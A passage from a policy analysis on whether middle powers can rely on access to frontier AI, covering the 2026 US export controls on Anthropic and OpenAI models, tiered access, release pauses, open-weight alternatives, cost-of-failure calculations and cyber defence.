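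The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, according to a notice that Willison (2026) quotes, and Anthropic restored access the next day. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

| Model | Who went without it | From | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | All customers worldwide | 12 June | 1 July | 19 |
| Mythos 5 | Selected American organisations | 12 June | 26 June | 14 |
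| Mythos 5 | Other approved users | 12 June | 1 July | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 | Everyone except about 20 partners | 26 June | 9 July | 13 |

The date when the restriction ended is least certain for foreign users of Mythos 5. Bove reports that both models were available again to their respective users on 1 July, but Anthropic's page for the Mythos models mentions only that access was restored to a set of US organisations.

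It is also unclear how much choice OpenAI had. Winter-Levy and colleagues write that the government barred the company from releasing GPT-5.6 publicly, while OpenAI calls this a request. A White House official told Axios that companies alone decide when to release their models (*Scoop*, 2026). A customer abroad loses the same service either way, but an informal request is harder to challenge in court than a written order.

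Most foreign customers lost little general capability in the outage, because GPT-5.5 Pro remained on sale and Fable 5 was only 0.8 ECI points ahead of it in Epoch AI's September scores. If Washington had cut off every American frontier model, those customers would have had to use GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model from 16 June, and would have lost 10.5 points.

### An unusual use of export law

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence. These letters take effect immediately and require no public consultation. The department had previously used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

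Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no earlier case in which the Commerce Department used these grounds to require a licence for foreigners from every country.

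A more basic legal problem is whether answering a foreigner's question exports anything. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable only sends and receives text, and never sees the weights or the code. Three Commerce Department opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, placed remote use of cloud software outside export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power to do so.

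The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, so access amounts to release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that engineers can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner that version as an export of the source code. Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory, in which a model's answer counts as controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a controlled item. That theory might justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters did not work.

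A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the order a week later. Doubts about the law give a middle power little protection, because Anthropic complied within hours and a lawsuit takes weeks or years. Congress could also remove those doubts by passing the remote-access bill.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that export controls only work where there are physical chokepoints. But the June order worked immediately, because people reach a closed model through its developer's service, which acts as a chokepoint. The argument is much stronger for open-weight models, which people can copy without permission.

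### Why access may stay scarce

In the May 2026 essay *Cut Off*, Leicht predicted that access to frontier AI would soon be scarce and selective, and that the US government would get involved. Of the reasons Leicht gives, chip shortages and high prices could pass, but worries about misuse and distillation, and the temptation to use access as political leverage, grow as models improve.

The first restrictions on Mythos were a response to the risk of misuse. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, so a developer may give access to defenders first, then to vetted customers, then to everyone. Such a restriction can be short. Anthropic wrote on 2 June that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release at Mythos level. It released Fable 5 seven days later, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview. But each new dangerous ability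 starts the staged release again, and Leicht expects defenders to need longer to deal with biological risks than with software flaws.

Distillation gives developers a commercial reason to limit who can use their models. If a rival can copy a model within six months, its developer has only those months to earn back the cost of research. Leicht therefore expects stricter identity checks and access rules that depend on a customer's country. This motive probably won't fade on its own, because copiers gain more from a model as its answers improve. Some employees of frontier companies told Leicht that better monitoring could solve the problem without broad restrictions.

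A shortage of chips also limits access to the best models. Selling another copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing, so a company like Microsoft wants every market it can get. Serving another customer with a frontier model takes chips that could have served someone else, which makes a large foreign market less attractive to an AI company. More data centres would ease the shortage, although better models also attract more demand. Leicht suggests that the United States might give its own companies first claim on American models' output, an idea that Congress has already considered for chips.

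Leicht argues that greater efficiency makes last year's abilities cheap but not the newest ones, and that frontier capabilities had been getting more expensive for years. Mythos prices have since fallen. Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview* gives the April price as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists $8 and $40, or 68 percent less, for a stronger model released seven months later. The cost of a finished job may have fallen less, because a newer model may use more tokens per job. Even so, price looks like a weaker barrier than it did in May.

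Leicht's last concern is that a government that controls access for security reasons can later use that control to win a trade dispute. The Trump administration often links unrelated issues in negotiations. The June episode is not a clear example of this, because the concessions that ended it came from Anthropic, not foreign governments.

### Tiered access in December 2026

Anthropic's current access tiers depend mainly on what a customer wants to do and whether it has passed vetting. Fable 5.2 is open to the public, while Mythos 5.2 is open only to approved security teams and life scientists. Both use the same underlying model, so their results differ only where Fable's safeguards take effect. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent, so a customer outside cybersecurity and biology loses almost nothing by using Fable.

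Anthropic also keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default to check for misuse, which may deter foreign ministries and hospitals from using the models. It is developing a system that would run those checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, and some existing security customers are exempt in the meantime.

OpenAI has similar tiers. In May, Claw Times described three: GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards, a less restricted version for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

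Whether tiered access leaves the public permanently behind depends on how often a developer finishes a new model and how long vetted customers have it first. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every five months and gives vetted customers a two-month head start. The public then has an older model for two months out of every five. If vetting and testing took six months, the next model would be ready before the public got the last one, and the public would always be behind. Leicht expects something close to this, with everyone getting unlimited access to a model only once its successor has entered the same process.

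Open-weight models limit how long restricting access to a model can keep its abilities scarce. In June, Anthropic expected many rivals to have models at the level of Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. GLM-5.3, which Anthropic's researchers likened to Mythos Preview, was out by late August. By 4 November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. Early access to the Mythos models therefore gave defenders only a few months' advantage over anyone willing to run a Chinese model.

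### Anthropic's release pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive described several measures that some news reports treated as one. Johnson (2026) quotes the passage on releases in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. It also delayed giving its own staff full use of one frontier model.

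Separately, Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that this does not affect the models already on sale. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on better ones.

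The release pause widens the gap that outsiders can't see, while the training delay narrows it. The total distance between the best internal model and the best open-weight model is the sum of two gaps: a hidden gap between the best internal and public models, and a public gap between the best public and open-weight models. Suppose every developer stopped releasing frontier models for six months while internal and open-weight models each kept gaining 14 ECI points a year. The public gap would shrink by 7 points and the hidden gap would grow by 7. Public rankings would show the second tier catching up, although the total distance had not changed.

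One company's pause has a smaller effect, because its competitors can keep releasing models. In Anthropic's own comparison, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon already beats Fable 5.2 on one test of business tasks. If OpenAI and Google keep releasing models, the best publicly available models will keep improving and Anthropic will lose customers to those companies.

A training delay reduces the hidden gap. At 14 points a year, a six-week delay amounts to about 1.6 points, or roughly a third of a four-month lead. The limits on internal use also slow research that could widen a lead. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for significantly more powerful models.

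For middle powers, a selective pause is a bigger problem than one that applies to everyone. If nobody can buy a model, a French start-up and an American one wait equally long for it. The French one falls behind only if Anthropic keeps supplying selected partners during the pause and most of those partners are American.

The second tier also limits how long such pauses can last. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which rules out a pause longer than the American lead over China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than that lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. A wider gap would make access to the best models more valuable, but it would also let American companies hold them back for longer.

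### Reasons to expect continued access

The June limits lasted less than three weeks, and both companies objected to them. American developers want foreign customers. Anthropic has opened an office in Seoul and agreed a partnership with Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company that will give Claude to 50,000 of its employees across 56 countries. Anthropic has data centres to pay for, so it would be reluctant to give up such business. The government also has a reason for restraint, because a long ban could, as Rozenshtein points out, shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

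Formal rules do not guarantee access. The White House official who spoke to Axios cited an executive order of 2 June that bars mandatory licensing of AI releases. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic under export law. Quartz (2026) reports that the limits on GPT-5.6 also went beyond the voluntary testing that the order set up.

Competition among American companies protects customers better against losing access to one company's models than against restrictions by the US government. Customers who lost Fable 5 could switch to GPT-5.5. But from 26 June to 1 July, the general public could not use the newest models from either Anthropic or OpenAI.

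The quick reversal may also have depended on Anthropic's inability to separate foreigners from Americans. The ban therefore cut off American businesses too, which gave the government a domestic reason to end it. Greenberg Traurig has since advised companies to work out which foreign nationals use these models and to review their access controls. If developers and their customers learn to sort users by nationality, the next order could cut off only foreigners, and few American customers would have reason to complain.

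According to Bove, Anthropic also committed in June to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, assign research staff to make sure they fit government priorities, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating ways around safeguards. Advance testing should make another sudden recall less likely. It also gives the government a regular chance to object before a model reaches foreign customers.

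Still, American allies have so far faced nothing like a long cut-off in peacetime. The June order shows that the government can deny access overnight, but the pressure to restore it was strong while close substitutes were available and Americans were affected too. Winter-Levy and colleagues expect much more aggressive restrictions if progress speeds up and the gap widens, because the best models would then be more dangerous and harder to replace.

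### Whether open-weight models will keep coming

Open-weight models are the obvious safeguard against such restrictions. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide in an evening. Neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government could disable copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro on other people's computers, although they could withhold its successors.

Chinese developers publish weights partly for commercial reasons. ORF Middle East describes a strategy of giving away basic models and charging for services built on them. Once a developer has enough paying customers, it may earn more by withholding the weights of its strongest model. In September 2025, Alibaba offered its strongest model, Qwen3-Max, only through its own services while publishing weaker Qwen models. A developer can also become less open gradually. Moonshot, for example, could extend the delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights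 from days to several months without formally abandoning open weights.

The Chinese government could stop publication too. In April it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a developer of AI agents that had moved from Beijing to Singapore. The order concerned ownership, not weights, but it suggests that officials expect to control Chinese-made AI even after it leaves the country. They may also come to see strong open-weight models as a danger to Chinese networks. Washington restricted Mythos 5 because of its cyber capabilities, and K3.1 Pro has similar capabilities, but no company can monitor how people use it.

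The United States could also make Chinese models harder to use. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning imports of AI technology developed in China, and a narrower bill later that year would keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies. ORF Middle East expects American officials to put growing pressure on countries that adopt Chinese models widely, as they did over telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE.

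A ban would affect some users much more than others. Alibaba has an agreement with Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, to run one of its Qwen models on Western infrastructure, and a ban could end that service quickly. A German manufacturer with the weights on its own machines could keep using the model, but might have to remove it from anything sold to American government customers. It would also still need chips, most of which are American.

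Nobody can recall open weights, which also creates risks for their users. As ORF Middle East points out, a permissive licence doesn't give users access to a model's training data or methods, so the model may contain hidden backdoors. If researchers find one, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't install it on other people's machines. Governments that worry about misuse can't withdraw a dangerous model after publication either, so they have a strong reason to prevent its publication.

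A sharp rise in cyber or biological capability could therefore lead the American and Chinese governments to restrict their countries' models at about the same time. A middle power's best fallback might then be a stored copy of K3.1 Pro. If the frontier kept advancing at its recent pace, that copy would fall another 14 ECI points behind every year.

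## Which uses need the best model and which do not

How much a country would lose by using Kimi K3.1 Pro instead of Claude Fable 5.2 depends on the job. Some jobs, such as subtitling a training video, only need a model that is good enough, and ability beyond that adds little. In others, such as checking prescriptions for dangerous doses, each failure can do serious harm, so a model that fails less often may be worth a much higher price. When two sides compete, as when a bank defends its network against intruders, the result depends on how their models compare.

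### Jobs with a threshold

In November 2026 a UN panel of AI scientists published a brief on how countries can build up their ability to use AI. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the panel thinks countries can use existing systems, adapt open-weight models or build their own. The panel considers the effect of frontier models on national productivity still uncertain. It thinks countries can adapt a language model at modest cost, using an open model, rented computing power and carefully chosen local data.

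The best evidence for this view comes from narrow systems. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises documented benefits that AI applications built for specific tasks have already brought in health and agriculture. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of East African farmers who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone. The farmers can use this model without a signal, but they would need one to reach a frontier model in a data centre.

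But the panel's advice offers less support for second-tier models than it seems. "Existing systems" can include American frontier models, so a country could follow the advice and still suffer if it lost access to them. And if the productivity gains from frontier models are uncertain, they could be large.

Writing in The Straits Times in 2026, Zenobia Chan argues in *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* that most governments, companies and citizens in the region should care less about having the best model than about price, local languages, political restrictions and the difficulty of changing supplier. Chan writes that differences in price matter more to many public agencies and small businesses than small differences in benchmark scores. Price and language directly affect whether a weaker model is good enough. Political restrictions and the difficulty of switching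 are reasons to avoid depending on one supplier, even if its model is much better.

A threshold can also be harder to reach in some languages. UNIN reports that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can get past their safety protections more easily in some of them. A model that answers patients' questions well in English may therefore be unsafe in Khmer. A frontier model might do better, but so might a weaker model trained on good Khmer data. A health ministry would have to test both to find out, ideally on questions written with native speakers.

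A country can count on less capability from models it runs locally. By Mozilla's figures, the best model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the leader on the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on a single AI chip scores 23 points below. A hospital that keeps patient records on its own machines may therefore have to use a model much weaker than the best open-weight one, though still good enough for drafting letters.

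### Is eight hours the dividing line?

According to Mozilla, open and closed models can both do tasks that take under eight hours, and neither can do tasks that take more than twelve. The twelve-hour figure is METR's task horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla estimates that open models lag by 4.4 months, which implies that the closed model's horizon is 1.74 times as long. That puts the open models' horizon at 6.9 hours, close to Mozilla's eight.

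A task horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, a failure rate few employers would accept. The success rate is roughly p = H / (H + t), where H is this horizon and t is the length of the task. The formula fits Kimi K2 Thinking, whose horizon at 80 percent success was about a quarter of its horizon at 50 percent.

| Length of task | Closed model (12-hour horizon) | Open model (6.9-hour horizon) | Difference |
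|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 87% | 5 points |
| 4 hours | 75% | 63% | 12 points |
| 8 hours | 60% | 46% | 14 points |
| 16 hours | 43% | 30% | 13 points |

On these figures, the gap is small on one-hour tasks and already substantial on four-hour tasks, with no sudden change at eight or twelve hours. The exact numbers are uncertain because METR has tested few open-weight models and its margin of error for Opus 4.6 is wide.

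Recent progress has also strengthened Mozilla's argument for its rule. The best models now handle tasks that take about a working week. If their time horizon is 40 hours and the ratio is still 1.74, the gap on one-hour tasks shrinks to less than 2 points.

Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, also lists areas where closed models still lead. In expert office work, Claude Fable 5 is 92 rating points ahead of Kimi K3. If the ratings work like chess ratings, evaluators would prefer Fable's work about 63 percent of the time. The gap is much larger when models must find several facts scattered through a text of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. On that task, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41 percent. A court searching a huge case file should therefore not assume that an open-weight model is good enough just because it answers short questions well.

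### When failures are expensive

Whether 75 percent success is much worse than 90 percent depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose the best model costs $15 a task and succeeds 90 percent of the time, while a cheaper one costs $6 and succeeds 75 percent of the time. The prices are close to what AISI's short cyber tasks cost with Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, but the success rates are made up for the example. If each failure costs F dollars, then

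expected cost per task = price + (chance of failure × F)

If a failure costs F dollars, the best model costs 15 + 0.10F dollars and the cheaper one 6 + 0.25F. The two are equal when 0.15F = 9, so the best model costs less overall once a failure costs more than $60.

| Cost of a failure | Best model | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $17 | $11 |
| $60 | $21 | $21 |
| $500 | $65 | $131 |

A clumsy product description might take an online shop's staff a few minutes to fix, which costs well under $60. An error in a customs declaration that holds up a container for a week would cost far more. A country that lost access to the best model would save $6 a task on the first job in the table, though its companies could already save that much by choosing the cheaper model. On the $500 job it would lose $66 a task.

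The calculation assumes that nobody catches a failure before it does harm. If a user can spot failures for free and simply try again, what counts is the price of a success. That is $8 for the cheaper model (6/0.75) and $16.67 for the best one (15/0.90), so the cheaper model wins however costly an uncaught failure would be. Programming is often close to this case, since automatic tests catch many errors. With a legal opinion, somebody has to read and check every attempt. If each check costs k dollars, the two models cost the same per success when

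(6 + k) / 0.75 = (15 + k) / 0.90

which gives k = $39. The best model is then worth its price whenever a check costs more than $39, perhaps half an hour of a professional's time. This assumes that repeated attempts fail independently. If a model makes the same mistake every time, retrying only adds to the bill.

A company with access to both models can do better by starting with the cheaper one and sending only its failures to the best one. If checking is free, that costs $9.75 a task on average, because only a quarter of tasks need the second attempt. If the models' failures are independent, 97.5 percent of tasks succeed. A company without frontier access has to send the failures to a person instead.

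A company without the best model can also limit its losses by having a person do the job. Suppose a person charges $150 and never fails. The cheaper model is worth using only if a failure costs less than $576, and the best model only if a failure costs less than $1,350. Between those two figures, companies with the best model can automate the job, while the rest keep paying people. If a failure costs $1,000, a company without the best model loses $35 a task, the difference between the person's $150 and the best model's $115. Comparing only the two models would overstate that loss as $141.

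The break-even point changes as models improve. If both models' failure rates fall tenfold, to 1 and 2.5 percent, and prices stay the same, the best model is worth its higher price only when a failure costs more than $600. The cheaper model would then be the better choice for many jobs where it had been too risky. But if prices also fall tenfold, the break-even point returns to $60, because the price difference has shrunk as much as the difference in failure rates.

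### Whether organisations use what they already have

The economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in *Three theses on AI value capture* that a lack of intelligence is rarely what holds organisations back. In their example, a tax authority looking for fraud can use existing models to compare declarations and pick out oddities. The slow part is justifying every decision against a taxpayer in law and defending it on appeal, and a better model speeds that up only a little.

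One precedent is American hospitals, which had computerised records for years without working out how to organise their work around them. From 2009 the US government spent $27 billion on moving hospital records onto computers. More than a decade later, doctors spent about half the day filling in those records and about a quarter with patients.

Current figures suggest that AI is at a similar stage. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which AI agents account for a single-digit percentage of activity in nearly every business function. Many more people use AI in simpler ways. According to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns*, a UN report in July counted over a billion weekly users, with far lower adoption in poorer parts of the world.

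Developers who use open-weight models complain less often about quality than about the difficulty of running them securely, legally and affordably. In Mozilla's 2026 survey with the research firm SlashData, 79 percent of developers used open models and 71 percent used closed ones, with half using both. When asked about their difficulties, 27 percent named infrastructure costs, 26 percent security or legal compliance, and 24 percent maintenance. Only 17 percent said that the models weren't good enough. However, developers who need the very best model may never have tried an open one, so the survey probably understates how often open models aren't good enough.

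The same survey found that open models reached production, meaning use in a finished product or service, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Larger companies did no better than small ones, and Mozilla blames a shortage of tools for running open models. This is a practical weakness for a middle power that expects to fall back on open weights, because its companies would have to learn to run the models as well as download them.

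Usage data from OpenRouter look more favourable to open-weight models. In August 2026, eight of its ten most-used models by tokens were open-weight, seven of them Chinese. But neither token counts nor developer numbers show where companies spend their money.

The value of a better model therefore depends on how widely a company uses AI. Suppose a second-tier model cuts the cost of the work it does by 30 percent and a frontier model cuts it by 36 percent. If that work makes up 5 percent of a company's costs, the company saves 1.5 percent with the weaker model and 1.8 percent with the stronger one. Doubling its use of the weaker model would save 3 percent, far more than upgrading would. If the work makes up 60 percent of its costs, the savings are 18 and 21.6 percent, and the 3.6-point difference could decide which companies survive in an industry with 5 percent profit margins.

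A better model may also make adoption easier, which complicates the economists' argument. An organisation has to change less to use a system that can handle messy records than one that needs clean data, so the workflow problems Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe might shrink as models improve. The tax authority would still have to defend its decisions on appeal.

### The argument from thin margins

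In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht bases the case for the best AI on competition. Leicht accepts that better work alone doesn't make the best AI necessary, just as a country doesn't need to hire only the most brilliant people. But Leicht expects AI to make competition faster and more international and to erode the advantages that protect established companies. A small difference in AI could then decide which company wins. High-frequency trading firms already pay enormous sums for an advantage of a few microseconds, and AI developers treat even slight differences between models as decisive.

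Both examples are unusual. A trading firm that is a microsecond late may get nothing, so its reward depends on being faster than its rivals. A furniture maker with slightly worse software still sells chairs, because customers also care about design, delivery and price. Leicht's mechanism requires most industries to become more like trading, which is still a prediction, since agents do only a small share of the work. Leicht is somewhat cautious, and sees a decent chance that at least some important uses will need the best AI.

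Leicht adds that governments may have to match the AI used by the people they govern. Companies and citizens could use AI to submit more regulatory filings, legal challenges and public comments than officials can read, by a wide margin. This seems to change the tax authority's needs, because taxpayers appealing against its decisions may have better AI than it does. An adequate model can probably handle the volume, because sorting and summarising appeals requires only a certain level of capability. Clever tax schemes are harder to handle, because an official with a weaker model may miss what someone has devised with a stronger one.

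Garicano and Saa-Requejo think AI developers, including whoever owns the best model, are badly placed to collect most of the profit. A business can switch models by changing a setting, whereas a Facebook user who leaves loses touch with friends. Cheap open-weight models also limit what developers can charge. The Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 costs $1.15 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. As long as such alternatives exist, most of the value goes to the businesses and people who use AI.

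Part of the rest goes to chipmakers, because AI developers have few other places to buy. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI chips took 9 percent of the output of one of the most advanced production lines at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in 2025, and would take 60 percent in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027. Developers also have to spend what they earn on the next model. They compare developers to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Its chief engineer won a Nobel prize in 1979, but by 1980 the company needed rescuing because it had spent its scanner revenue trying to stay ahead.

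This is a good argument against assuming that a country must own a frontier developer to profit from AI, but a much weaker argument that the country can manage without frontier models. If competition passes the benefits of the best models on to users, a German manufacturer without access misses the benefits that a Korean one with access gets. The limit on prices also depends on open-weight models staying close behind. If the gap widened, frontier developers could charge more for whatever only their models can do.

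The economists concede that coding might be an exception, because an AI developer could learn from how customers use its product and so keep improving faster than rivals. They also count rationed access among the worst risks for Europe. Leicht agrees that middle powers have little chance of building frontier models. The two sides disagree mainly about how much better a company does with today's best model than with one from six months ago.

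### Rationing in *Europe 2031*

In June 2026 a group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors published *Europe 2031*, a scenario of how the continent could decline over the following five years. In the scenario, a shortage of computing power drives the economic decline. The shortage becomes so severe that in 2029 the United States rations the use of frontier models by country and keeps most of the capacity for itself and a few allies. Most of Europe falls into the second tier, where American cloud companies halve the computing power they supply. Better-equipped foreign companies take customers from European firms, and an American AI company buys struggling carmakers for their factories and industrial data.

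One of the group, Juijn, explained the reasoning in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. European regulation assumes that American companies can't afford to lose European customers. That assumption fails if they can sell all their chip-hours elsewhere.

In the scenario, European companies suffer mainly because they get too little AI, which is a different problem from having a slightly weaker model. A bank that can process only half its loan applications is in trouble even if its model is excellent. Running more open-weight models wouldn't solve this, since they need chips too, and in the scenario the United States and China ban open-weight frontier models. Europe's growth is also slower in the scenario partly because Europe is slow to adopt AI, which better access wouldn't fix.

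Events soon gave the scenario some credibility. *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, in The Parliament Magazine, notes that the American order cutting foreigners off from Fable 5 came two days after the scenario was published, though the scenario had placed such a block in 2029. But the order arose from a dispute over safeguards and ended within three weeks, so it shows that Washington can cut access suddenly but provides little evidence about rationing caused by scarce chips.

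The critic Frederike Kaltheuner objects that the story dramatises the danger of ignoring a real threat but leaves out the cost of preparing for one that never comes. That cost could be large. A government that signs long contracts for frontier access at scarcity prices has less to spend on training its staff and reorganising its offices, where the evidence on adoption suggests most of the gains are now. Another reply, *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry*, accepts that policy advice needs guesses and value judgements but complains that a gripping story hides them. The most important guess here is that computing power will be scarce enough for American companies to turn away paying customers.

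### Cyber defence

Cybersecurity is the clearest case in which the model a defender needs depends on the model attackers use. A year-old model may be good enough for a hospital until criminals start using a newer one. In June, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reported that access to Anthropic's Mythos model was limited to the company's partners, most of them American, and Britain's AI Security Institute, and that the EU was being offered it. According to the paper, most other governments and central banks risked becoming dependent on American companies for their defence.

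Attackers don't need an invitation. CyberScoop notes that they can already get capable models as open-weight downloads, as older commercial products or on the black market. Defenders therefore want better models than the attackers', and want them sooner, so that they can find and repair flaws first. A simple formula shows how much a head start is worth. Suppose a new model can find flaws that earlier ones missed. The number of days for which a defender is exposed is then

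days exposed = D + R − L (or zero, if that is negative)

D is the number of days until the defender gets the model, R is the time the defender takes to find and repair the flaws, and L is the number of days until the attackers get an equally good model. The table sets L at 150 days for attackers who wait for open weights, which is within the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI reports. It sets L at zero for attackers who have frontier access from the first day, for example through a stolen account.

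| Defender | D | R | Exposed to attackers using open weights | Exposed to attackers with frontier access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early access, slow repairs | 30 | 90 | 0 days | 120 days |
| Late access, slow repairs | 120 | 90 | 60 days | 210 days |
| No frontier access, slow repairs | 150 | 90 | 90 days | 240 days |
| No frontier access, fast repairs | 150 | 3 | 3 days | 153 days |
| Early access, fast repairs | 30 | 3 | 0 days | 33 days |

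An organisation that makes repairs in three days is nearly safe from criminals who use open-weight models, even without frontier access, because it can run the same models. Early access matters far more against an opponent that has the best model, such as a well-resourced state. A defender without frontier access is then exposed for five months, even if it makes repairs quickly.

Most attacks so far look more like those in the criminals' column. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports what Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed by 24 November. Since September, attackers had made much more use of software that lets AI agents search for ways into a network. They ran it on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. The agents are fast, thorough and cheap, and they can run continuously. But they were exploiting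 familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten passwords and unprotected connections, and the NCSC said good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

For most organisations, then, the first priority is competent maintenance, which doesn't need a frontier model. But the NCSC can judge only the attacks it knows about, and it says that today's tools are easy to detect, which may change if their makers start to value stealth. A country's defences also include thousands of hospitals, councils and small companies that have never followed good practice. In 2017, before attackers had AI to help them, a worm that disrupted English hospitals spread to more than 200,000 computers worldwide.

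*Europe 2031* describes a wave of ransomware in 2027, set off by an open-weight model as capable as Mythos. The victims are organisations that had already switched to weaker European AI, which Germany and France had just proposed to require for critical public-sector work. Models of roughly that ability actually arrived in the second half of 2026, earlier than in the scenario. Attacks rose, but the NCSC blames neglected security basics, and its account gives no sign that users of second-tier AI suffered more than others.

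The NCSC has nonetheless become more worried about frontier AI, and on 1 December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* explains that two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test AISI has built, which contained no planted flaw. The NCSC advised exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing fixes within hours. An attack on an unknown flaw is harder to stop by good practice alone, because no fix exists yet. If open-weight models reach this level after AISI's usual lag, ordinary criminals could have the same ability by the summer of 2027.

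Until then, organisations with the best models can use the time to find flaws in their software. Expert Insights quotes Paul Chichester, the NCSC's operations director, as saying that the British government was using frontier models to find flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to discover. An earlier NCSC assessment judged that keeping pace with frontier AI would almost certainly be critical to cyber resilience over the next decade. Everyone gets much of the benefit through software updates, except for programs that an organisation wrote itself. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the maintainers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month.

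A better model doesn't help attackers and defenders equally, though. An attacker loses little if an AI agent breaks something, while a hospital can't risk an agent shutting down machines that patients depend on. David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automatic defences are not yet reliable enough. Access to frontier models would therefore help defenders find flaws long before they could trust the models to stop an attack in progress.

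### Military and scientific rivalry

Outside cyberspace, there is little public evidence about military contests. Leicht argues that an army with worse AI than its adversaries accepts a dangerous weakness, and that attackers could also use near-frontier models to develop chemical and biological weapons, but admits that nobody knows whether AI will favour attack or defence. Much military work, such as translating intercepted messages or planning deliveries of spare parts, only requires a certain level of capability, so a second-tier model would suit it. The case for needing the best model is stronger for systems that fight each other directly, but armed forces rarely publish how theirs perform, and many have to run on computers too small to hold a frontier model.

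A country whose companies depend on patents could lose a great deal if others make scientific discoveries first. If two laboratories pursue the same drug and one finishes in ten months and the other in twelve, the first may get the whole patent. Second-tier models are further behind in research mathematics than in most other subjects, so researchers who depend on them may lose more of these races than the general lag suggests. But anyone can use a published proof or an openly described protein, so a country that mainly wants to use discoveries loses little when someone else makes them first.

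## What middle powers can do

A government setting AI policy in 2026 doesn't know how large the gap will be when the policy takes effect. Winter-Levy and colleagues therefore lay out four scenarios, based on how fast the frontier advances and how large the frontier premium is.

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slower progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
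| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group has systems nobody else can easily copy. Huge amounts of computing power bring huge gains, developers have learned to block distillation, and the American lead over China grows quickly. The US government then has a reason and the means to restrict the best models. Allied governments might keep some access, but the public would get very little. The United States gains most, and a middle power does well only if it holds something the American AI industry needs.

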